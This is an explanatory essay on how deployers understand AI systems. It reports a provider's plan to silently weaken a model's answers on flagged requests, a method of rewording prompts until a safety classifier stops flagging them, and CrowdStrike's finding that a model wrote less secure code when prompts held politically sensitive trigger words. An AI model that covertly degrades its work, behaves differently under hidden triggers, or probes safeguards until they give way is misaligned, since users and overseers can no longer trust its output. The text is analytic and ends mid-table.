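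*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests without falling back or telling the user, but Anthropic would limit how effective its answers were. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or training a small set of additional weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might not match the risks of their models. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break the terms.

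A customer who had read page 13 knew that the rule existed and roughly what it covered, but could not tell whether it had affected a given answer. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes this problem for a small deployer. Ready's travel app uses a search-ranking model that Ready trained. If Claude gave bad advice about such a model, Ready could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

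Even people who wrote about the safeguard misunderstood it. Ready gave the 0.03% as a share of developers, but Anthropic had estimated a share of traffic. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the system would default to a less capable model, which the original passage had ruled out. A deployer who believed this report might look for a different model name in the responses, find none and conclude that the rule had not been applied.

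The policy quickly drew objections. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Safety researchers had a more immediate problem, because much of their work involves training and examining language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the researchers its author had talked to could tell whether their own projects would trigger the rule.

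Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic changed the policy so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said. It kept the restriction itself, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

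### What secrecy gains and costs

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic defended secrecy by saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. The argument about probing is sound, because someone who sees every refusal can reword a request until the refusals stop, and software can do this thousands of times. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly alters prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. A slightly worse answer or a subtle bug gives such a method much less information. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, adds that a provider that reveals each flag must compensate by flagging a much wider range of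 requests, including more harmless ones.

Users cannot report a silent rule's false positives because they cannot see them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers, and that a silent rule removes both this feedback and much of the pressure to act on it. The rule's scope could also grow, and outsiders would notice at most that the model seemed worse.

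People suspect a hidden rule in more queries than it affects. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which is otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic, suggests that having people worry about hidden interference in 3% of queries is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3%. Those figures are illustrative, but they point to a harm that Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% left out. This is probably the larger harm for deployers, because a firm can plan around a visible refusal but has to second-guess every disappointing answer that might fall under an invisible rule.

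If secrecy is so effective, why did Anthropic not use it against cyberattacks, where misuse could do more immediate harm? Speed may be part of the reason, since Anthropic described the invisible safeguard as a way to launch quickly, and it had tested its visible cyber classifiers extensively.

The broader classifier did flag some harmless work. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user reported a downgrade to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without the notice. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier LLM development among the categories with low volumes of false positives, but it gave no rate and still warned that harmless machine-learning work could trigger the classifier. It also charges for refusals in this category, to disrupt attempts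 to get around its safeguards at scale. This deters probing by making it expensive rather than by hiding the result, so honest customers can at least see what they are paying for.

### The odds of meeting a rare rule

Suppose a rule affects 3 requests in 10,000, the rate Anthropic estimated for its invisible safeguard, and a deployer tests 500 requests drawn at random from all traffic. Each request has a 0.9997 chance of avoiding the rule. The chance that at least one of the 500 meets it is therefore

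1 − 0.9997^500 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. The deployer would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance. Even then, it might not notice. If the rule is silent, the evidence may consist of a few slightly weak answers among thousands of normal ones.

However, hardly any organisation faces the average rate. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent a typical number of requests. The rule would then affect 0.03% ÷ 0.1%, or 30%, of their requests. If they sent ten times the typical number, it would still affect 3%, and a random sample of 500 of their own requests would almost certainly include an affected one. The other organisations would never trigger the rule, however much they tested their own requests.

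The same reasoning applies to visible rules. The reported figure that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions was an average across users who included programmers, novelists and accountants. A hospital relying on that figure might have expected too few fallbacks, because its requests were mostly about medicine, where the launch version fell back most of the time. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. Requests from the same conversation tend to share a topic, and may share a fallback, so 500 requests from ten long conversations are a much weaker test than 500 from separate ones.

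### Fallbacks that users can see

Some fallbacks lead to a model at least as strong as the one they replace. In September 2025 OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI wanted these conversations to get a more careful response. When testing began later that month, some users who preferred GPT-4o objected to being moved. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models temporarily and message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but users had to suspect a particular switch before they could check it.

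The main providers' APIs now give developers more information. Google's documentation for its Gemini API describes filters for several kinds of harm, with thresholds that developers can adjust, and the API returns a reason when it blocks a request. Anthropic's API returns the category of each refusal and, if another model takes over, the name of the model that answered.

| System | Condition | Response | What the customer can find out |
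|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, at launch | Request appears to concern frontier LLM development | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Only that the rule exists |
| Claude Fable 5, current API | Classifier flags the request | Refusal, or fallback if the developer has enabled it | The category, if there is one, and the model that answered |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Conversation appears sensitive | A more careful model answers | The active model, by asking |
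| Gemini API | Harm rating passes a threshold | Blocked request or answer | The reason for the block |

This information goes to the developer's software, and a nurse sees it only if the firm that built her assistant chooses to display it. The firm may also miss it, since Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so monitoring that counts only errors will not show them. When a later request goes straight to the fallback model, the response lacks the usual marker of a handoff because no model declined that request, and the developer has to check the model name and the usage record instead. Anthropic also does not publish the default routing for each model, so a developer who needs to know the substitute in advance has to name one.

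### Conditional behaviour without a written rule

A model's behaviour can also change under certain conditions without anyone having written a rule for it. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 wordings of the context, some of which mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to writing the code. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

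In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so the behaviour must come from the model rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

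CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It favoured the explanation that training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", might have had the side effect of giving it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in other models, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made the model worse in general. The model might also have learned from weaker code associated with particular places or groups, or inferred from the context that the customer had modest needs. CrowdStrike's results do not distinguish well between these explanations.

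Chance could account for some of the difference in the Tibet case. If each wording ran five times on all 50 tasks, 27.2% is 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. That gap would be surprising for a single wording chosen in advance, but less surprising for the most striking of 121 wordings. The Falun Gong refusals are much harder to attribute to chance.

Whatever the cause, a deployer would not have learned about this behaviour from any changelog or list of filters, and DeepSeek may not have known about it. It would also affect deployers very unevenly. A charity that supports Tibetans and says so in its system prompt could include the trigger in every request, while a company testing the same model on ordinary programming tasks might never include it.

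## How researchers measure the accuracy of mental models

To measure the accuracy of someone's mental model of an AI system, a researcher could ask them to describe the system or test what they expect it to do. Either method could be used to find out whether programmers at a charity that supports Tibetans know that one word in a system prompt might make their code less safe. The two methods can give different results for the same person, and researchers do not always have a good reason for choosing one over the other. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies, found that the kind of system and the habits of the research community influenced the choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is.

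### Describing the system

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that researchers typically use structured interviews or ask people what they are thinking while they do a task, such as searching the web. In a think-aloud session, people describe their thoughts continuously without prompting. Researchers then search the transcript for beliefs about the system. To judge whether those beliefs are accurate, they need a correct description of the system to compare them with. If the AI system is rented, the provider may be the only one who has that description.

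Many interview studies do not try to score accuracy. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 people at Microsoft who were building tools in which several AI agents work together. The developers walked through their tools, and the researchers used cognitive maps, diagrams of how a person's ideas connect. The developers saw the agents as a team of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers. This finding can help designers guess what such people will expect of the tools, but it does not establish whether a "reviewer" agent catches the mistakes a human reviewer would.

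Drawings and written explanations give an interviewer less opportunity to suggest answers. A nurse might draw her notes going into a box marked "AI" and a grade coming out, with no provider, router or filter in between. A researcher can then count the missing parts and wrong connections. However, drawings show conditions poorly, since an arrow does not indicate that a request takes a different route when forty patients are waiting. Written explanations can include conditions, but they favour people who write well, and someone has to judge how closely each one matches the system.

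People may also act on beliefs they never mention. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models in ways that surveys and think-aloud sessions do not. Hospital software could similarly record how often a nurse overrides the assistant's grade. But a nurse who overrides the grade for dizzy patients may believe the assistant misjudges them or may be following a new hospital protocol, and the log looks the same in both cases.

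### Why self-ratings mislead

The quickest method is to ask people how well they understand a system, but their ratings tend to fall once they have to demonstrate that understanding. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and first showed it by asking people to explain things like bicycles and tides.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using an AI that came with explanations. Participants, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online, acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests. Each request came with an AI's estimate of the risk of default, and shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered that estimate. After the researchers tested their understanding of the AI, participants thought they understood it less well than before.

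Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students to rate their understanding of how ChatGPT works. The average was 4.17 out of 7. Eighty of the students then wrote a step-by-step account of how ChatGPT produces an answer, and their ratings fell. The other 90 read a university's warning about submitting ChatGPT's text as their own, and their ratings rose, although the warning was mostly about fraud, unreliable sources and detection. A deployer's notice about an AI system could easily make staff feel better informed without teaching them how the system behaves. Elsayed and Verheyen did not test what the students knew, so the lower ratings may not have been accurate either. The students who lost confidence did not become less willing to submit ChatGPT's text.

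One cause of the illusion, which Chromik and colleagues take from earlier psychology, is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. A manager who has just learned the words "router" and "classifier" might make this mistake. Explanations can make the illusion worse. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that they make people feel they understand more, and that people then mistake this feeling for an ability to intervene.

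Understanding a system better may not help people supervise it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani and colleagues showed each of 48 people one of two videos about a writing assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. One video covered only how to use the assistant, while the other also explained how it works. People who saw the fuller video understood the assistant better, but their cover letters had more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the effect may not be robust. Still, researchers who want to know whether staff will catch mistakes should test that directly instead of relying on a comprehension score.

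### Predicting what a system will do

In a prediction test, researchers show participants new inputs, ask what the system will do, and count how often the participants are right. Participants don't have to put their knowledge into words. The largest recent example is the January 2026 experiment by Popowski and colleagues, with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts.

Popowski and colleagues wanted to test their theory that people can predict an algorithm only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its concept comes readily to mind, compact if people can treat what it does as a single concept, and aligned if it applies that concept as they would. They claim that nothing else is required, so the complexity of the software should not matter.

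The 25 algorithms covered every combination of these criteria. Sorting by the number of likes met all three. So did sorting by quality of writing, even though a large language model, GPT-4o, supplied the scores. Sorting by the proportion of commas is trivial for a computer but not available, because few readers would think of it. One algorithm was not compact because it subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by the views. The researchers made some algorithms misaligned by adding random noise to their rankings.

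Each participant saw a feed of political posts from X, ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked. They practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each pair whether they were right. They then took a test on new pairs without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The 5 algorithms that met all three criteria, on average | 85% |
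| The least predictable of those 5 | 79.6% |
| The most predictable of the other 20 | 61.6% |
| The other 20, on average | 54% |
| Participants whose explanation matched the algorithm completely | 97.5% |
| Participants whose explanation was completely wrong | 55% |

The gap between 61.6% and 79.6% supports the theory, since meeting one or two of the criteria helped very little. But the experiment made prediction easier than it would be in most workplaces. The test compared posts the algorithm had ranked very high with posts it had ranked very low, whereas a nurse needs to predict borderline cases. The experiment's design also partly guaranteed the evidence for alignment, because nobody can reliably predict a ranking that contains random noise. And the algorithm never changed, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice an update.

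### Good predictions from wrong explanations

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants to describe how their algorithm worked. Two of the researchers rated every description from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match), and their ratings agreed closely. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants, or 11%, gave a description that strongly or completely matched the algorithm. Of these, 125 were among the about 250 people who saw one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. Roughly half of the people in this group therefore worked out the rule, even under favourable conditions.

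Yet 8% of all participants, about 100 people, predicted at least 80% of the test pairs correctly with an explanation that was wrong or only weakly related to the algorithm. This was possible because the features of a post are often correlated. Many people who saw the likes algorithm thought that retweets, replies or views also counted, and on the posts in the experiment, ranking by any of these gave the same order as ranking by likes. One participant scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words first, although the algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm favoured first-person pronouns, predicted almost every pair correctly by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old.

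Such people can know when a system's behaviour changes without knowing why. Suppose two people have been predicting the likes algorithm perfectly, one from likes and the other from retweets. A new batch of posts then arrives in which popular posts get few retweets. The person using retweets starts to make mistakes and rightly senses that something is different, but may well blame an update. The person using likes keeps predicting correctly and has good evidence that the algorithm is the same. In the hospital example, only the counterpart of the person using likes can tell a change in the patients from a change in the assistant.

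A wrong explanation can also hide a change. If the platform switched from ranking by likes to ranking by retweets while the two still gave the same order, neither the person who looked at likes nor the person who had always looked at retweets would notice, because the outputs would not differ. Both would get full marks on a prediction test using those posts, before and after the switch.

Questions about altered inputs can separate the two. The researcher takes a post, doubles its likes, keeps its retweets the same and asks a person whether it will move up the feed. The answer is accurate if the system does what the person expects when the researcher runs both versions. Popowski and colleagues suggest similar tests for future work, such as asking whether people can edit a post so that it ranks higher. The method's main weakness is that it tests only the changes the researcher thinks of. A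 researcher who had never heard of the triage assistant's queue rule would change the patient's age or symptoms but not the number of people waiting. Some changes also produce cases that would never occur, such as a post with more likes than views, and answers about those cases are weak evidence of how well people understand the system in ordinary use.

Most participants who got the algorithm wrong fell back on familiar ideas. When the algorithm did not use likes, views or similar counts, 44% of participants still believed it did. More than 50 participants described adding new features to their explanation when practice questions contradicted it, usually without saying how the features combined. An explanation such as "views, retweets, date posted" is hard to disprove because some combination of those features would fit almost any ranking. Hospital staff may do the same by adding "and it's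 probably been updated" to whatever they already believed.

### Expectations of success

Staff often need to judge whether a system will be right, even if they cannot predict exactly what it will say. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied these judgements with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of marks. In their experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. In the model, the estimated score *x* depends on two hidden quantities:

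x = f(a − d)

Here *a* is the ability the participant attributes to the other player, *d* is how difficult they think the set was for that player, and *f* converts the difference, with some noise, into a score from 0 to 12. Kelly and colleagues compared a version of the model with one general ability and a version with a separate ability for each topic. The version with separate abilities predicted people's later estimates better, which suggests that people distinguish between an AI's strengths and weaknesses.

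Participants in a study by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI's abilities in different topics to rise and fall together much more than another person's, although the researchers had chosen AIs and people with similar scores in each topic. Without feedback, participants estimated that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Those who saw the true scores after each set of questions adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, their estimates for each topic had not settled on the AI's actual performance. A hospital team with the same bias might see its AI assistant improve on chest pain after an update and assume that it had also improved on dizziness.

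In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to how it will answer another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks.

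When users generalise wrongly about what a model can do, a better model can perform worse in practice. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the second model is good at mathematics may give it all three kinds of problem. If the user sends equal numbers of each, the model gets a third of them wrong. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets everything right.

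To score people's beliefs, Vafa and colleagues used

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where *b* is the estimated chance that the model is right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1 for *α* corresponds to a person who uses the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, and a value of 99 to one who wants to be 99% sure. At the first setting, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best of the eight models tested, with a score of 0.569. At the second, they fitted it worst, with 0.379, because people were too confident about questions it got wrong.

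This second result is weaker than it sounds. The best model at that setting, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. Vafa and colleagues also used a program trained on the survey answers to estimate people's beliefs about each pair, so the scores do not come directly from users of GPT-4. The AIs in both studies are far out of date, and people have had years to get used to newer ones. The methods remain useful for measuring overconfidence, but they do not test whether people know what a system will do when it fails, or what might make it start failing.

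### Do these methods suit generative systems and agents?

Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people bring expectations to generative AI from human teamwork and from conventional machines, which do the same thing every time. They say both sets of expectations mislead people because these systems are superhuman at some tasks and have hidden weaknesses at others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) contrasts AI with a paper notebook. Nobody needs a theory of why a notebook inserts a word or reorganises its pages, but people who work with an AI have to keep anticipating what it will do and revising their picture of it.

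If people's mental models have to keep changing, a single interview or test soon goes out of date. Sanchez and colleagues ask how researchers can capture these changes and which methods suit current AI systems. Prediction tests in particular are hard to use with agents. A person might predict which of two posts a feed algorithm will rank higher, but no one could predict all of the fifty steps a coding agent may take.

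A system that uses a language model is not necessarily hard to predict. Several of Popowski and colleagues' algorithms ranked posts by GPT-4o's ratings. People accurately predicted the two that met all three criteria, but scored only slightly above 60% on one that ranked posts by how much they mentioned time, a concept that does not readily come to mind. An agent's open-ended output is probably a greater obstacle, but researchers can often reduce its behaviour to a simple question, such as whether a coding agent will read a certain file or request permission before deleting one. Since the agent's behaviour may vary from run to run, researchers should ask people for a probability and compare it with how often the agent takes that action over many runs. This would leave out much of what an agent does, but it would cover mistaken beliefs about which files the agent can read, as in the .gitignore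 example.

### What a study of deployers would need

Most participants in these prediction experiments were online workers who answered alone about a system new to them. A study of the hospital would have to recruit people who use, maintain or buy the triage assistant, and ask about decisions they actually make. Such people are few and hard to reach. When Naik and colleagues contacted 18 people from online developer communities, only one replied, and all 13 people they interviewed came from Microsoft. Researchers would probably need to study several hospitals and ask each person many questions.

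Researchers would also have to test people separately and then together, because the hospital's nurses, engineer and procurement officer each know something the others do not. If the group does much better than its best member, the hospital has the knowledge but may not be combining it in daily work. If the group does no better, either the knowledge is missing or people cannot combine it even when tested together.

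Researchers need to build test cases specifically for rare triggers. The system may also change during the study, so that an answer that was correct in one session is wrong in the next. Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with a planned update, but a provider's updates may come without warning. Researchers would therefore need to rerun every test case on the day of each session and keep the dated results.

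To run a test for the hospital, researchers could prepare 60 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair have identical arrival notes but differ in one thing about the system or its circumstances, such as the version of the assistant or the number of patients waiting. The researchers run each case 20 times to distinguish a real shift in the usual grade from chance. They choose the pairs so that the grade shifts in 30 and stays the same in 30, and tell participants this. Without that balance, someone who believed that the assistant never changes could get nearly everything right.

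Participants first give the probability that the grade differs in each pair. The researchers score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the grade shifted and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A nurse who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and one who gives 0.9 to every real shift and 0.1 to every other pair scores 0.01. A colleague who is certain that the assistant never changes scores 0.5, which is worse than admitting ignorance.

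The researchers then reveal which grades shifted and ask why. Because everyone now has the same facts, a person who forecast badly can still do well on this part. For each shift, participants divide 100 points among four possible causes (an update, a conditional rule, a change in the data, or chance) and write a short explanation. They also answer a few questions about altered inputs, where the right answer depends on the cause. Some cases should include a change to the hospital's own forms, and some should show a single odd run, so that "the provider updated it" is not always the right answer. The researchers report this score separately and never average it with the first.

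| | Explains the cause correctly | Explains it wrongly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts shifts well** | Can flag affected patients and advise on a remedy | Can flag affected patients, but may propose the wrong remedy |
| **Forecasts shifts badly** | Can interpret a shift once someone else has found it | Needs help with both |

An engineer who reads release notes but never sees patients might fall in the bottom left of the table, and an experienced nurse in the top right. Asking them both whether they "understand the assistant" would not reveal this difference.

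It is much harder to mark staff on why a grade shifted than on whether it did. The hospital can confirm a shift by running the cases on both versions, if it can still reach the old one, but it may need the provider's records to establish the cause. Researchers could instead make the changes themselves in a test copy of the assistant, so that they know the cause of every shift. This would test whether staff can diagnose changes in general, not whether they understand what their provider did in February. For the live system, researchers should leave the cause unscored when nobody can document it. They should also score beliefs about the provider's purpose separately, because staff may correctly identify an update and still be wrong about what it was for.

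## What an update does to users' learned expectations

A nurse who has used a triage assistant for some time has learned which kinds of case it gets wrong, so she checks its grades on those and accepts the rest. Researchers call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. An update can move this boundary, and a nurse who doesn't know it has moved will keep checking the kinds of case the assistant used to get wrong.

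### Learning when to accept advice

People learn when a system is likely to be wrong mostly by taking its advice and seeing what happens. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants could request a new translation when they thought an error would cause a question-answering system to fail. Their choices improved gradually as the questions went on.

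*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that people may react too little to each success or failure. Someone who has seen a language model invent a fact may go on distrusting it after many correct answers. This caution is sensible when one odd answer means little, but after an update it leads people to keep judging the new version by the old one. The paper proposes showing users a tally of verified answers. The tally would have to restart at every update to describe the version in use.

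### The experiment with Marvin

Research on how updates affect these habits goes back to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of their *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts it on those patients, she makes mistakes she would not have made before the update.

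To test this, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which online workers inspected boxes with the help of an AI called Marvin. Marvin labelled each box as defective or not, and the player could accept the label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers decided at random which boxes were defective, so players could learn which kinds of box Marvin got wrong, such as blue square ones, but not how to recognise a defective box themselves.

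Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Marvin's advice was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted it would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per box.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. Another group got a compatible update, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. The remaining group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some boxes it used to get right.

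Players who got the compatible update did better than players whose Marvin never changed, while those who got the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate than the original. The second group's scores had levelled off before the update, fell just after it, and levelled off again once the players had learned the new boundary.

The payoffs made this result more likely. For a player with perfect knowledge of the boundary, the better Marvin was worth 3.4 cents per box instead of 3.2, or 15 cents more over the remaining 75 boxes. A single mistaken acceptance cost 16 cents. If relearning took six such mistakes, the player would need another 480 boxes to earn the money back. The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate system can make a team perform worse for a while. How long this lasts depends on how large the improvement is, how serious the mistakes are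 and how quickly people relearn. Staff also need enough time to relearn before the next update, and DeepSeek once replaced a version after seven days.

### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues measured how well an update preserves old successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old triage assistant grades 80 of 100 patients correctly. The new one grades 90 correctly but gets 8 of the original 80 wrong. It still grades 72 of those 80 correctly, so its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9, and it also corrects 18 of the 20 old errors. All 8 new errors are in cases where an experienced nurse had learned to trust the assistant.

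The payoffs from the game give a sense of what this costs.

| How the user decides | Earnings on 100 cases, old version | Earnings on 100 cases, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Accepts the 80 cases the old version got right and checks the other 20 | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| Knows exactly when the current version is right | $3.20 | $3.60 |

A user who keeps her old habits after the update loses half her earnings and does worse than a newcomer who accepts every output. She gains nothing from the 18 cases the update corrected, because she still checks them herself.

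Other researchers count the same 8 cases as "negative flips", but their percentages are not always comparable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 10% here. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all cases, which gives 8%.

The score also weights every case equally, regardless of which users see it. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it introduces no errors in the cases where that user trusts the system. If all 8 new errors concern dizzy older patients, the update may be locally compatible for a children's clinic but very disruptive for a geriatric ward.

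Ordinary retraining does not protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new version performed better in all six pairs, but compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most deployers would probably see higher scores, because these updates were drastic and few providers would release a product trained on 200 examples.

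Training normally minimises a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λ × D

Here *D* equals the new version's loss on a case if the old version got that case right, and zero otherwise. With λ set to 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts double. Raising λ made updates more compatible, with little loss of accuracy at first and steeper losses later. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

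### Do the results apply to language models?

Language models make new errors after updates. Sheng and Lu compared six pairs of small open models, in which the newer version was between 4 and 29 percentage points more accurate on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In five of the pairs, the old version solved between 43 and 125 of a set of 164 programming problems, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu always took the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the failures.

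On a multiple-choice test, new errors fell largely on questions where the old version was already unsure. In those five pairs of versions, when a question that only the old version got right was compared with one that both got right, the old version had been less confident about the first 74% to 84% of the time. On the programming problems, the figure was between 44% and 64%, where 50% is no better than chance. A programmer who had learned to check only the code the old model was unsure about would therefore have had little protection against new errors.

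How people respond to an update is less clear. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied chat logs of people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In their last sessions with the old model, they phrased their requests in much the same way each time. After switching, their wording varied about as much as a newcomer's, as though they had begun exploring again. But these users had chosen the new model and knew they were using it, whereas a silent update gives people no such reason to explore.

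Neither study repeats the 2019 experiment. Sheng and Lu's study involved no users, and the comparison of wording in chat logs does not measure whether people's decisions got worse. The game also differs from triage. Players found out at once whether they had been right to accept Marvin's advice, whereas a nurse may never learn what happened to a patient. Marvin's errors also depended on two or three visible features, while a language model's errors are probably much less regular. Both differences should make relearning harder for the nurse. But she can sometimes see from the patient that a grade is wrong, while players could tell nothing by looking at a box.

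Updates to language models probably cause a loss like the one in the 2019 result, since this requires only that people rely on past successes and that an update turns some of those into failures. The size and duration of the loss in that result do not apply to language models.

### Why explaining the current version is not enough

Hatherley distinguishes update opacity from two more familiar kinds. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the training data produced a model's parameters. Inference opacity means they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Hatherley treats update opacity as a kind of inference opacity that involves two versions of a model and the relation between them.

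Most explanation tools describe only the current version of a system. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced that version's result. Suppose the triage assistant explains that it gave a dizzy patient a low grade because her blood pressure was normal. The January version may have used the same blood pressure reading but given more weight to her age. An explanation of today's grade can be correct and still leave the nurse unable to say why the grade changed.

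One objection is that the nurse doesn't need to know why grades changed if tests have shown that the new version is more accurate. Hatherley replies that what matters is how well the person and the system perform together, which better average accuracy does not guarantee. The example of the 100 patients supports this. But the objection has some force, because Marvin's players needed only to know that it failed on blue squares, and did well without ever learning why. A list of the kinds of patient whose grades have changed might restore most of a nurse's performance, and she would need the reason mainly for patients unlike any on the list.

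Until better remedies exist, Hatherley often prefers models simple enough to read. A hospital could compare two versions of a short scoring rule line by line, but it can't do this with an assistant built on a language model, so it depends on information from others.

Each of the obstacles to getting such information that Ferrario and Hatherley identify calls for a different response.

| Failure | In the invented hospital | What would help |
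|---|---|---|
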